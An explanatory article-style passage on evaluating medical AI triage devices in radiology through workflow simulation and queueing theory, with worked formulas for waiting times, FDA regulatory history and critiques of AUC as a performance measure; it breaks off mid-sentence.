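# Evaluating clinical AI by simulating the workflow around it

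## Diagnostic models, reading lists and turnaround times

Workflow simulation evaluates medical AI by placing a diagnostic model inside a computer model of the clinic that will use it, where patients arrive, scans pile up and a limited number of doctors read them. The evaluator then measures how long patients wait and which patients wait longer than before. Researchers have taken the method furthest in radiology, where hospitals use AI to pick out scans that look urgent and move them up the radiologist's queue. Most of the evidence concerns this use, called AI triage.

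The more common way to evaluate a diagnostic model leaves out the clinical workflow. A developer collects scans with known diagnoses, runs the model on them and reports how well it separates sick patients from healthy ones, often as a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

### The path of one scan

When a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath, the doctor may suspect a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse) and order a chest X-ray, the most common radiological examination in the world according to *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*. A radiographer takes the image, and it joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. At some point a radiologist reads it and writes a report. The report goes back to the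 doctor, and if the pneumothorax is large enough to need a chest drain, somebody puts one in.

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) splits this path into nine stages, from choosing the examination and getting its billing approved to follow-up. The worklist belongs to the sixth stage, after the machine produces the image and before anyone interprets it. Most of the AI research the paper reviews focuses on later stages, image analysis and reporting.

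Many hospitals read scans in the order they arrive, known as first-in, first-out (FIFO). Doctors can mark a request as urgent, but Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) note in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* that these labels ("critical", "ASAP", "STAT") are often incomplete or ill-defined. So a patient with a collapsed lung may well wait behind a dozen routine check-ups.

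Wait time and turnaround time are easy to confuse. Wait time is the time the scan spends in the queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures it from when the image enters the queue to when a clinician first looks at it. Turnaround time runs from the end of the scan to the report, so it also includes the reading.

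Waiting can make up most of the turnaround time. Baltruschat and colleagues examined records of 1,408 chest X-rays from two separate weeks at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. Turnaround averaged 80 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to 1,041 minutes (more than 17 hours), although an experienced radiologist needs only several minutes to report a chest X-ray. The researchers attributed the rest to factors such as night shifts, shift changes, breaks and backlogs. Triage can redistribute this waiting time, but it doesn't shorten the reading itself.

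Wait time is easier to work with in theory, but turnaround time is what hospitals can usually look up. The hospital system in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) logged when a radiologist closed a case but not when the radiologist opened it, so the investigators had to estimate reading times from the gaps between consecutive closures. Results for wait time and turnaround time can be compared directly only if the AI does not change how fast radiologists read. In that case, a minute off the average wait is also a minute off the average turnaround.

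### Where the triage device comes in

An AI triage device sits between the imaging machine and the worklist. It scores each new image for one or more urgent findings and flags it if the score is high enough. The computing takes almost no time. The Hamburg model needed 21 milliseconds per image on a graphics card and about a third of a second on an ordinary processor. Depending on the product and the hospital, the system may then move the flagged scan up the worklist, or send a message to a specialist's phone while the ordinary reading goes on.

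Either way, the radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote this into the legal definition of a triage device. Under the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020), the device notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. It may not highlight any part of the image or remove any case from the queue, and the hospital's usual care remains the default for every patient. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry adds that the device provides nothing from its analysis beyond triage and notification. A radiologist who opens a chest X-ray flagged for a suspected pneumothorax therefore still has to look for it on the image.

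AI triage can delay the reading of urgent scans, so it is less safe than it looks, even though a human eventually checks every scan. Among the risks in the FDA's order are that the device may fail to prioritise a scan with a real finding, and that flagging one patient's scan may delay others. A test on old scans can measure how often the device misses a finding or raises a false alarm, but not how many minutes of delay those mistakes cause.

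### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

A triage model gives each scan a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which scans are flagged. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag.

Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, an FDA research poster, work with a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 89% and a prevalence (the share of all patients who have the disease) of 10%. For 1,000 patients, those assumptions give:

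| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 801 | 806 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model wrongly flags only 11% of the patients without the disease, but they outnumber the patients with it nine to one, so there are slightly more false positives (99) than true positives (95). The share of flagged patients who have the disease is the positive predictive value, here 95 out of 194, or 49%. This value changes with prevalence even if the model doesn't change. If only 1% of the patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 8%.

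Prevalence in turn depends on which patients one counts. Mastrianni and colleagues calculate sensitivity and specificity over the scans the device processes, but prevalence over the whole queue. Suppose the 1,000 scans in the table share a worklist with 3,000 scans of other kinds, which the device ignores. With the same classifier, prevalence in the worklist drops from 10% to 2.5%, and the device flags just under 5% of the list instead of 19%. Each flagged scan can then move ahead of far more unflagged scans.

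Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves. The operating point is the threshold in use, with the sensitivity and specificity it gives. The AUC is the area under the whole curve, and it equals the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a model that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

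With the same AUC, a model can send very different numbers of scans to the front of the reading queue, depending on its threshold. The Hamburg model for pneumothorax caught 82% of cases at a threshold where it also flagged 5% of the scans without a pneumothorax. At a lower threshold it caught 95% of cases and flagged 20% of the scans without one. Applied to 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the higher threshold would flag 127 scans and the lower one 275.

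### What a flag is worth

Suppose a radiologist needs ten minutes per scan, and a scan arrives from one of the 95 sick patients whom the model flags correctly. If the worklist is empty and the radiologist is free, the radiologist opens the scan immediately with or without the flag, so the device saves no time. If twelve scans are already waiting, the patient waits about two hours under FIFO. The flag cuts that to the few minutes left on the scan in progress, provided that none of the twelve is flagged too. Each of the twelve then waits ten minutes longer. If one of them belongs to any of the five sick patients whom the model missed, the device has delayed a patient it was meant to help.

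Sensitivity and specificity are identical in all of these cases because they describe only the classifier. The patient's benefit also depends on how busy the radiologists are, how many false alarms compete for the front of the list, whether anybody looks at the flag, and whether a doctor is free to act on the report when it arrives. An ROC curve doesn't show how these factors affect patients, so workflow simulation tries to estimate it before (or instead of) trying the device on a real hospital's patients.

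### Triage devices since 2018

The first triage device, ContaCT, came to the American market in February 2018, after the company Viz.ai applied to the FDA the previous September. The software analyses CT scans of the brain for signs of a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries that causes a severe kind of stroke. Ordinarily, a radiologist reviews the CT and then alerts a neurovascular specialist. ContaCT texts the specialist while the radiologist is still reviewing the scan. In its announcement, the FDA stressed that doctors should not rely on the software alone to make or confirm a diagnosis.

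Viz.ai supplied a test of the algorithm on 300 CT images against two neuroradiologists, and a clinical study showing that the software could notify a specialist sooner. Only the clinical study addressed time. The FDA's decision created a new class of device, so later manufacturers could use the quicker 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The rule for these devices, published in January 2020, kept the distinction between accuracy and time. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate "effective triage" and gives improved time to review as the example, but leaves the choice of an "appropriate measure" open.

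Time to review is harder to measure than sensitivity. A manufacturer can measure sensitivity on archived scans, but time to review also depends on the hospital's workflow. Estimating it requires running the device in a working hospital or building a model of one, and the result may not hold for another hospital.

Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, counted more than 87 cleared triage devices in November 2025. A newer total is hard to establish because the available lists are partial. The third-party tally *Product code QAS* lists 87 clearances from 31 companies between 2018 and 2026, but QAS is only one of two FDA codes for triage software. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list, which the agency does not claim is complete, shows eleven triage devices with decisions between March and September 2025, two of them under the other code, QFM. The full total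 is therefore somewhat above 87 and still growing. In November 2026, one company received its third triage clearance for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

The FDA has so far refused to loosen the procedure. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that in April 2026 the agency turned down a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage devices, from premarket review under certain conditions. One of the FDA's reasons was that understanding the clinical process around one condition may not carry over to another, so a manufacturer's success with one triage device is weak evidence about its next.

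FDA clearance doesn't mean that anyone has shown a device benefits patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device, in all specialties, that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The census rests on published studies and public trial records. Its authors concede, in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that the agency also has information that clinicians cannot read, such as manufacturers' reports. Even allowing generously for that, hospitals buying a triage device mostly have to rely on its sensitivity and specificity, perhaps with some evidence about notification times.

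Researchers began to fill the gap at about the time the first devices arrived. In 2019 Annarumma and colleagues reported that a neural network could help triage chest X-rays in real time. Baltruschat and colleagues objected that this work focused on building the AI system, did not realistically simulate the clinic, and left out the longest turnaround times. In their own study, published in November 2020, they rebuilt the Hamburg worklist from the hospital's records and reported the longest turnaround times as well as the averages.

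In *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory* (2021), the FDA's Samuelson, Chen and colleagues observed that triage devices were spreading through clinics while doubts remained about how to assess their effectiveness rigorously. They used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting in line, to calculate how much time a device saves for the sick patients it catches and how much time those it misses lose. Their early result was that a device helps most in a busy clinic, when it moves a small number of scans ahead of a large number of others. The group later turned the approach into a software tool called QuCAD, and in 2025 extended it to clinics that run several triage devices at once.

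## How a priority queue turns sensitivity and specificity into minutes

The FDA group's model of a single triage device calculates how long patients with the disease wait on average, with and without the device. Its inputs are how often scans arrive, how long a reading takes, how many radiologists are on duty, how common the disease is, and the device's sensitivity and specificity. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) presents the full model. An earlier preprint, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), starts with a simpler version that has one radiologist. This version needs little more than school algebra and already shows most of the larger model's behaviour.

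### One radiologist, random arrivals

Suppose one radiologist reads every scan, and a reading takes T minutes on average whether or not the patient is sick. Scans arrive at random, at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which short readings are common and very long ones rare. Under this distribution, a reading has T minutes left on average no matter how long it has already lasted, which is doubtful as a description of radiology. Thompson and colleagues use the distribution as a first step and plan to test it on clinical data.

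Traffic intensity, written r here, is the work arriving divided by the work the radiologist can do. At 10 minutes per scan, the radiologist can read six scans an hour, so if 4.8 arrive per hour, r is 0.8. Even at r = 1, the queue grows without limit, because the radiologist can't use idle time to read scans that haven't arrived yet.

Without a triage device the radiologist reads in FIFO order. Let Pₙ be the share of the time when exactly n scans are in the system, counting the one on the screen. Over a long period, the count must step up from n to n + 1 as often as it steps back down. Steps up happen at the arrival rate and steps down at the reading rate, so Pₙ₊₁ = r·Pₙ. Since all the shares add up to 1,

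Pₙ = (1 − r)·rⁿ

At r = 0.8, the radiologist is idle 20% of the time and has ten or more scans on hand about 11% of the time. The average number of scans waiting or being read is r/(1 − r), which is 4.

Little's law converts this count into time. In any steady system, the average number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. Four scans present and 4.8 arriving per hour means that each scan stays 50 minutes. Ten of those are the reading itself, so the wait is 40 minutes. In general:

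W(FIFO) = T·r / (1 − r)

The wait is 4.3 minutes at r = 0.3, 10 minutes at r = 0.5, and 90 minutes at r = 0.9. When a radiologist goes from 80% to 90% busy, their workload rises by an eighth, but patients wait more than twice as long.

### Adding the device

The device now splits the worklist in two. The share of scans it flags is

p = prev·Se + (1 − prev)·(1 − Sp)

where prev is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 89% used earlier are averages that Thompson and colleagues took from the clearance summaries of 82 FDA-cleared devices. At 10% prevalence they make p 19.4%.

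Assume for now that the radiologist breaks off an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives, and later resumes it at the same point. Unflagged scans then can't delay flagged ones at all. The flagged scans behave like a small FIFO queue of their own, with traffic r₁ = p·r, which is 0.155 when r = 0.8:

W(flagged) = T·r₁ / (1 − r₁)

That comes to 1.8 minutes.

An unflagged scan has to sit through all the work that was there when it arrived, flagged or not. This takes 40 minutes on average, as under FIFO, because the backlog contains the same amount of reading in whatever order the radiologist does it. The scan's own reading adds 10 minutes. Meanwhile new flagged scans keep arriving and going ahead, and they take up a share r₁ of the radiologist's time. Those 50 minutes of work therefore have to fit into the remaining 84.5% of the time, which stretches them to 59.2 minutes. Without the scan's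 own reading, the wait is 49.2 minutes:

W(unflagged) = T / ((1 − r₁)·(1 − r)) − T

The 49.2 minutes include about 1.8 minutes when the radiologist has started reading the scan but has set it aside for a flagged one. The wait before the radiologist first opens the scan is 47.3 minutes.

The device flags a share Se of the patients with the disease and misses the rest, so their average wait is

W(diseased) = Se·W(flagged) + (1 − Se)·W(unflagged)

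In the example, sick patients wait an average of 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2, or 4.2 minutes, which is 35.8 minutes less than before. More than half of the 4.2 minutes comes from the one sick patient in twenty whom the device misses. Patients without the disease wait 44 minutes on average, 4 minutes longer than before.

The same device saves very different amounts of time in quieter and busier departments. These are the waits in minutes, with everything except the traffic held fixed:

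| Traffic intensity | FIFO | Flagged | Unflagged | Diseased, average | Saving for the diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.8 | 40.0 | 1.8 | 49.2 | 4.2 | 35.8 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 111.2 | 7.6 | 82.4 |

Thompson and colleagues report the benefit as a difference in minutes rather than a ratio, arguing that clinicians have a better feel for ten minutes saved than for "three times faster". For example, in the table at r = 0.3, the device makes the sick patients' wait five times shorter but saves them less than three and a half minutes. Clinical studies also usually report a difference in minutes, and for stroke that difference can be used to estimate how many patients end up less disabled.

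The FDA papers give two different figures for the time saved at r = 0.8. The text of the 2023 preprint gives "about an hour" at r = 0.8 and about 2 minutes at r = 0.3, and the 2024 journal article repeats both figures. In both papers, the caption of the summary chart gives roughly 36 minutes for r = 0.8, with the same prevalence and reading time and a single radiologist. The formulas also give roughly 36 minutes. For the device to save an hour, the radiologist would have to be busy about 87% of the time.

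### Where the minutes come from

Putting the formulas together and simplifying gives a single expression for the saving:

saving = W(FIFO) · (Se − p) / (1 − p·r)

Sick patients save a fraction of the FIFO wait, and that fraction depends on the classifier. In the example it is 0.756/0.845, or 89%. Se − p is the share of sick patients flagged minus the share of all patients flagged, which equals (1 − prev)·(Se + Sp − 1). A device that flagged scans at random would flag the same share of both, so Se − p would be zero and sick patients would save no time, however busy the department.

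Prevalence has only a small effect on the time saved. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the saving at r = 0.8 is 36.7 minutes if 1% of patients have the disease and 33.1 minutes if 30% do. Thompson and colleagues also found a small effect at this traffic level. At 1% prevalence, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms, but the device still flags only 12% of the list, so the queue of flagged scans stays short. A low positive predictive value is therefore a weak argument against a triage device where waiting time is concerned, though it may be a strong one if radiologists come to ignore the flags, which the model assumes they don't. Moving the threshold differs from changing prevalence because it changes sensitivity and specificity together.

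### The average patient waits as long as before

Among 100 patients at r = 0.8, the ten with the disease save 35.8 minutes each, or 358 minutes in all. The 90 without it lose about 4 minutes each, also 358 minutes in all, so the average over all patients is still exactly 40 minutes. The device moves delay from one group to the other without adding reading capacity.

This is a case of Kleinrock's conservation law, which Virtamo proves in the lecture notes *Priority queues*. The backlog is the total reading time, in minutes, still needed to finish all the scans that have arrived. Each new scan adds its reading time to the backlog, and each minute of reading removes one minute, whatever the order, provided the radiologist never sits idle while scans are waiting. So the order can't change the average backlog. If all types of scan take equally long on average, the order also can't change the average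 number of waiting scans or, by Little's law, the average wait. The law in its usual form covers radiologists who finish each scan before starting the next. In the FDA example it also holds with interruptions, because all reading times follow the same exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing in the next minute is the same whichever scan is being read.

When reading times differ, the law fixes only a weighted average wait, in which each class of patients is weighted by the reading time it takes up, so the plain average can change. In Virtamo's example, letting people with a single page go ahead of those copying a whole report shortens the average wait at a copying machine. A triage device could do the same if flagged scans were quicker to read. The FDA group thinks it is more likely to lengthen the average wait, since a radiologist who finds a problem has to document it and perhaps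 phone the doctor.

In a second version of their model, Thompson and colleagues kept the average reading time at 10 minutes for sick patients' scans and set it to 5, 10 or 15 minutes for the others. The sick patients saved the most time when the other scans took longest. Sick patients are a minority, so under FIFO they mostly wait behind people without the disease, and moving ahead of those people saves more time when their scans take longer to read.

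### A second radiologist, or a perfect classifier

Suppose the hospital leaves the device out and puts a second radiologist on the same worklist. The same 4.8 scans an hour now meet twice the capacity, so the traffic intensity falls from 0.8 to 0.4. For two radiologists reading from one FIFO list, the wait is

W = T·r² / (1 − r²)

or 1.9 minutes. Every patient now waits about as long as the flagged patients did with the device, including the sick patients whom the device would have missed and all the patients without the disease. Almost nothing is left for triage to save.

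Now suppose instead that the hospital keeps one radiologist and buys a perfect classifier, with sensitivity and specificity of 100%. It flags exactly the 10% of patients who have the disease. They wait 0.9 minutes, which is 39.1 minutes less than with no device and 3.3 minutes less than with a typical cleared device. Everyone else waits 44.3 minutes. Adding a second radiologist without any device shortens every patient's wait by 38 minutes. This doesn't settle what a hospital should buy, since a salary costs more than most software, but it suggests that in a department this busy, adding staff helps more than further improving accuracy.

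If a department adds a second radiologist and its number of scans doubles, each radiologist is still busy 80% of the time, but the FIFO wait is only 17.8 minutes, because a scan stuck behind a long reading can go to whichever radiologist finishes first. The device then saves the sick patients about 16 minutes instead of 36. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared one and two radiologists. Calculations for a single radiologist therefore give the largest estimate of the time a device saves.

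The full FDA model adds interrupting cases, which are scans that a doctor asks to have read immediately. These go ahead of all other scans, including flagged ones. The time the device saved hardly changed even when half of all scans were interrupting cases. Thompson and colleagues think this is because interruptions delay patients about equally with and without the device, so the effect cancels out in the difference between the two waits.

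With several radiologists and three classes of scan, there is no longer a simple formula. The state of the department is a set of counts (interrupting, flagged, unflagged), each of which can grow without limit. To simplify this, the FDA group uses recursive dimensionality reduction, a method by Harchol-Balter and colleagues. With one radiologist, no unflagged scan can leave while a higher-priority scan is present, so the method merges all the states with higher-priority scans into "busy periods". Only the length of a busy period matters for the unflagged scans. The method replaces the complicated true distribution of that length with a simpler one that has the same first three moments (roughly, its average, spread and lopsidedness). With two radiologists, there are six kinds of busy period. The approximation gets worse as the number of radiologists and classes grows, and the group warns that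 it may be inaccurate beyond five radiologists.

### Whether the radiologist stops mid-scan

The calculations so far assume preemptive reading, in which the radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one appears. In non-preemptive reading, the radiologist finishes the current scan first. Many radiologists probably work this way.

At r = 0.8, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time when a scan is flagged, and the current reading then has 10 minutes left on average, under the exponential assumption. The expected wait for that reading to finish is therefore 8 minutes. Flagged patients wait 9.5 minutes, instead of 1.8 with preemptive reading. Unflagged patients wait 47.3 minutes, slightly less than under preemption, because their readings are not interrupted. Patients with the disease wait 11.4 minutes on average and save 28.6, compared with 35.8 with preemptive reading.

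With equal reading times, the non-preemptive saving is always r times the preemptive one. Finishing the current scan first therefore reduces the saving by 20% at r = 0.8 and by 70% at r = 0.3, from 3.4 minutes to 1. In a quiet department there is rarely a queue, so a flag can save time mainly by making the radiologist interrupt the current scan.

Mastrianni and colleagues simulated both habits for brain scans with 30-minute readings and a device for large vessel occlusion. At r = 0.8 preemptive reading saved about 1.25 times as much time, wherever they set the device's threshold, and the advantage shrank towards nothing as traffic approached 1. Both results match the formula, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. (Their paper prints a pair of formulas for two classes under a non-preemptive heading that are really the preemptive ones. Their formulas for several ranked classes are the correct non-preemptive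 kind.)

The choice matters because the FDA's software, *QuCAD* (2023), assumes preemption. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists may prefer to finish the current scan first, but they keep the assumption because, they write, evaluations of triage devices assume that radiologists read flagged cases at once, which maximizes the benefit. A time saving calculated with QuCAD is therefore better read as an upper estimate than as a forecast.

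The newer tool, multi-QuCAD, lets the user choose between preemptive and non-preemptive reading. According to the FDA's catalogue entry of May 2026, though, it offers only simulation, not a theoretical result, for non-preemptive reading when there is more than one radiologist, any interrupting cases, or unequal reading times. Most departments meet all three conditions.

### More than two priority classes

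*Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Alan Cobham, 1954) gives the average wait for any number of priority classes. Its formula for one server allows any distribution of service times. Virtamo derives the formula one class at a time, assuming non-preemptive reading, in which a reader finishes the current case before starting a more urgent one.

Let R be the average time left on the scan in progress when a new scan arrives, counting zero if the radiologist is free. A scan in class 1, the most urgent, waits for R plus the class 1 scans already in line. By Little's law, reading those takes r₁·W₁ on average, where r₁ is the traffic from class 1. So W₁ = R + r₁·W₁, which gives W₁ = R/(1 − r₁). A class 2 scan waits for R, for everything in classes 1 and 2 ahead of it, and for any class 1 scans that arrive while it waits. Solving that equation, and continuing down the classes, gives

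Wₖ = R / ((1 − σₖ₋₁)·(1 − σₖ))

where σₖ is the combined traffic of classes 1 to k, and σ₀ is zero. The FDA example has R = 8 minutes, σ₁ = 0.155 and σ₂ = 0.8, and the formula returns the 9.5 and 47.3 minutes given above.

For preemptive reading, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* gives the average stay, including the reading:

stayₖ = Rₖ / ((1 − σₖ₋₁)·(1 − σₖ)) + Tₖ / (1 − σₖ₋₁)

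Rₖ counts only scans of classes 1 to k, because lower-priority scans can no longer delay them, and Tₖ is the average reading time in class k. With two classes and equal exponential reading times, subtracting the reading time gives the flagged and unflagged waits from the FDA example.

*Triage effectiveness* also applies the formula outside radiology, to an emergency department with five levels of urgency. The triage system there assigns both time-critical and other patients to all five levels, mistakenly placing some time-critical patients near the bottom. In radiology, the extra levels are useful when a hospital runs several devices at once and ranks their flags by urgency.

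It also shows that when a department can't keep up (r above 1), the lowest class's wait grows without limit, but the classes above it can still have short, stable waits. With traffic of 1.1 and the same device, flagged patients under preemptive reading would wait only 2.7 minutes while the unflagged queue grew every day, so a hospital that monitored only flagged cases would miss the problem.

R equals half the sum, over all classes, of the arrival rate times the average squared reading time, so it depends on how much reading times vary as well as on their average. Exponential reading times averaging 10 minutes give the R of 8 minutes used above. If every reading took exactly 10 minutes, R would be 4 minutes, and every non-preemptive wait in the example would halve. The FIFO wait would be 20 minutes, and the device would save 14.3 minutes instead of 28.6. Real reading times probably fall between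 these two cases, so the exponential assumption may well overstate the time the device saves.

A more serious limitation is that all these formulas describe a steady state, in which scans arrive at the same average rate at all hours and the same number of radiologists is always at work. If a reading takes five minutes, a single radiologist always on duty would have to be busy 94% of the time to produce Hamburg's 80-minute average turnaround. The researchers there attributed that turnaround to night shifts and breaks, which the formula leaves out. A department can be lightly loaded on average and still have a long queue at seven in the morning. FDA and University of Chicago researchers have since compared the single-device model with real reporting times in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*.

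## What AUC says about clinical benefit and what it leaves out

The formulas for waiting time with a triage device use its sensitivity and specificity, the prevalence of the disease and the traffic on the worklist, but not AUC. A hospital that knows only that a device has an AUC of 0.95 can't work out how many minutes it would save, if any.

AUC does not account for the threshold in use, prevalence, calibration (whether 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease), time, or whether anyone is free to act on the result. It also does not account for the unequal harm of a missed case and a false alarm, which most of the statistical debate about AUC has focused on.

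### One AUC, many thresholds

The device in the queue example has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, which is one point on its ROC curve. We can draw the rest of the curve if we assume that the scores of healthy and sick patients follow normal distributions of the same width, with the mean for sick patients 2.87 standard deviations higher. One threshold then gives the device's sensitivity and specificity, and the AUC is 0.979. A weaker model, whose distributions are 1.68 standard deviations apart, has an AUC of 0.883 and reaches 80% sensitivity at 80% specificity.

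The table shows the savings for the same radiologist as before, who is busy 80% of the time, takes 10 minutes per scan and interrupts the current scan to read a flagged one. Prevalence is 10%.

| AUC | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Share of worklist flagged | Minutes saved per sick patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.979 | 1% | 70.7% | 8.0% | 26.8 |
| 0.979 | 11% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 35.8 |
| 0.979 | 50% | 99.8% | 55.0% | 32.0 |
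| 0.979 | 90% | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 13.2 |
| 0.883 | 20% | 80.0% | 26.0% | 27.3 |

The stronger model can save between 13 and 36 minutes, depending on its threshold. At its strictest threshold, it saves slightly less time than the weaker model. A buyer who compared only AUCs would pick the stronger model without learning how much the time saved depends on the threshold.

The saving is zero at both ends of the curve, because flagging nobody or everybody leaves the list in order of arrival. Thompson and colleagues plotted how the saving rises and falls between those ends for a device with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. They also coloured the whole ROC plot by minutes saved, so readers can look up any operating point, including those below the diagonal, where the device would delay sick patients. They put the largest saving on their curve at roughly 40 minutes, which must be rounded up,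 since even a perfect classifier saves only 39.1 minutes in such a clinic.

The curve is fairly flat between its ends. The stronger model does best at a false-positive rate of about 17%, where it saves the average sick patient 36.1 minutes, but any rate from 8% to 30% saves at least 35. A small error in setting the threshold therefore makes almost no difference. The best threshold also depends on how busy the clinic is. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the best false-positive rate falls to about 9%. In a busy clinic, a missed patient waits a long time, so accepting more false alarms to miss fewer people is worthwhile. The best threshold is the same whether the radiologist interrupts the current scan to read a flagged one or finishes the current one first.

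*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* describes the same pattern for CT scans of the lung arteries in Chicago. With three radiologists and daytime exam traffic, the predicted time saving rises, levels off and then falls as the device flags more exams, reaching zero when it flags all of them.

That last zero depends on the device analysing everything on the worklist, and most devices don't. Take the earlier worklist of 4,000 scans, of which the device can analyse 1,000. If it flagged all 1,000, they would still go ahead of the other 3,000, and at the same traffic each sick patient would wait 37.5 minutes less. The real device, at 95% and 89%, saves them the same 37.5 minutes, so a rule that always put this kind of scan first would help them as much as the AI does. The model's accuracy benefits the other 3,000 patients, who wait 42 minutes with the device and 52.5 minutes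 under the rule. In Chicago, lung scans were only about 2% of the exams in the records used to model the workflow, so such a rule would have delayed the other patients much less.

### Prevalence and calibration

AUC does not change with prevalence, because it compares one sick patient with one healthy patient. In *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2015), Halligan, Altman and Mallett list this among the advantages that supporters claim for AUC, but also consider it a weakness. A test that finds a few more cases per hundred sick people changes many diagnoses in a clinic where most patients are sick, but hardly any in a screening programme, where few are. This matters less in a reading queue than they suggest, because prevalence has little effect on the minutes saved, as the wait formulas showed.

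Calibration is separate from ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91, but the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would then avoid advanced surgery even for women almost certain to have cancer.

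A triage device shows a flag instead of a probability, so a radiologist can't be misled by the probability, but the same fault can still appear as a shift in the scores. Suppose a new hospital uses a different scanner, and every score from the stronger model comes out one standard deviation lower. The ranking of patients hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.979. But at the manufacturer's threshold, the device now catches 74% of cases instead of 95%, and the saving drops from 35.8 to 28.1 minutes. If the scores instead shift up by the same amount, the device flags 47% of the worklist and saves 33.7 minutes. A hospital that checked only the AUC after installation would not notice either shift.

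### The harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm

Failing to flag a collapsed lung can be dangerous, whereas a false alarm mostly makes another patient wait a little longer. Halligan and colleagues object that AUC, which averages over all thresholds, treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important. They cite one study in which patients and health professionals would accept 2,250 false positives to find one more colorectal cancer, and another in which women would accept 500 to find one more breast cancer. They add that the slope of the ROC curve at any point sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of error, regardless of what patients value.

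Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, took this criticism further. He granted that AUC is a single number with an intuitive meaning, and that different researchers will get the same value from the same data because they have no settings to choose. But he pointed out that it can mislead when two ROC curves cross, which they usually do. In one comparison he cites, only one of ten datasets had a classifier whose curve was the highest throughout.

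Two devices whose ROC curves cross can have the same AUC but save different amounts of time in the queue. For example, one device has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, another has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and each gives only a yes or a no. Joining each device's point to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives both an AUC of 0.875. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the more specific device saves 30.0 minutes and the more sensitive one saves 34.6.

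Hand's main argument was about the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms, and it applies even when the curves don't cross. Every threshold is the best choice for some ratio of these harms. If missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm, the threshold should be low, and if the two are about equally bad, it should be higher. Someone who doesn't know the ratio can find the smallest loss the model could achieve at each of a range of ratios and average these losses, giving more weight to more plausible ratios. Hand showed that one minus the AUC is an average of this kind, apart from a factor that depends only on prevalence. However, its weights come from the model's own scores, so thresholds near which many patients score get more weight.

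For both models in the table, about half of the healthy patients score below the healthy average. For the stronger model, a threshold at that average is the best choice if a missed case is 555 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the weaker model, it is the best choice if a missed case is 37 times as harmful. So nearly half of the weight in the stronger model's AUC goes to harm ratios above 555, while nearly half of the weight in the weaker model's goes to ratios above 37, even though the disease and the patients are the same. Hand compared this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. His replacement, the H measure, applies one fixed set of weights to every model. He recommended that researchers who know more about how harmful each error is should also report results with their own weights.

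Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on somebody always choosing the best threshold for each harm ratio. They thought this too optimistic, since a threshold tuned on one set of patients may be wrong for the next. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen patient, and that every balance of costs is equally likely. Then the expected loss falls in a straight line as AUC rises, and the assumptions about costs are the same for every model. If the sick and the healthy count equally, the loss is

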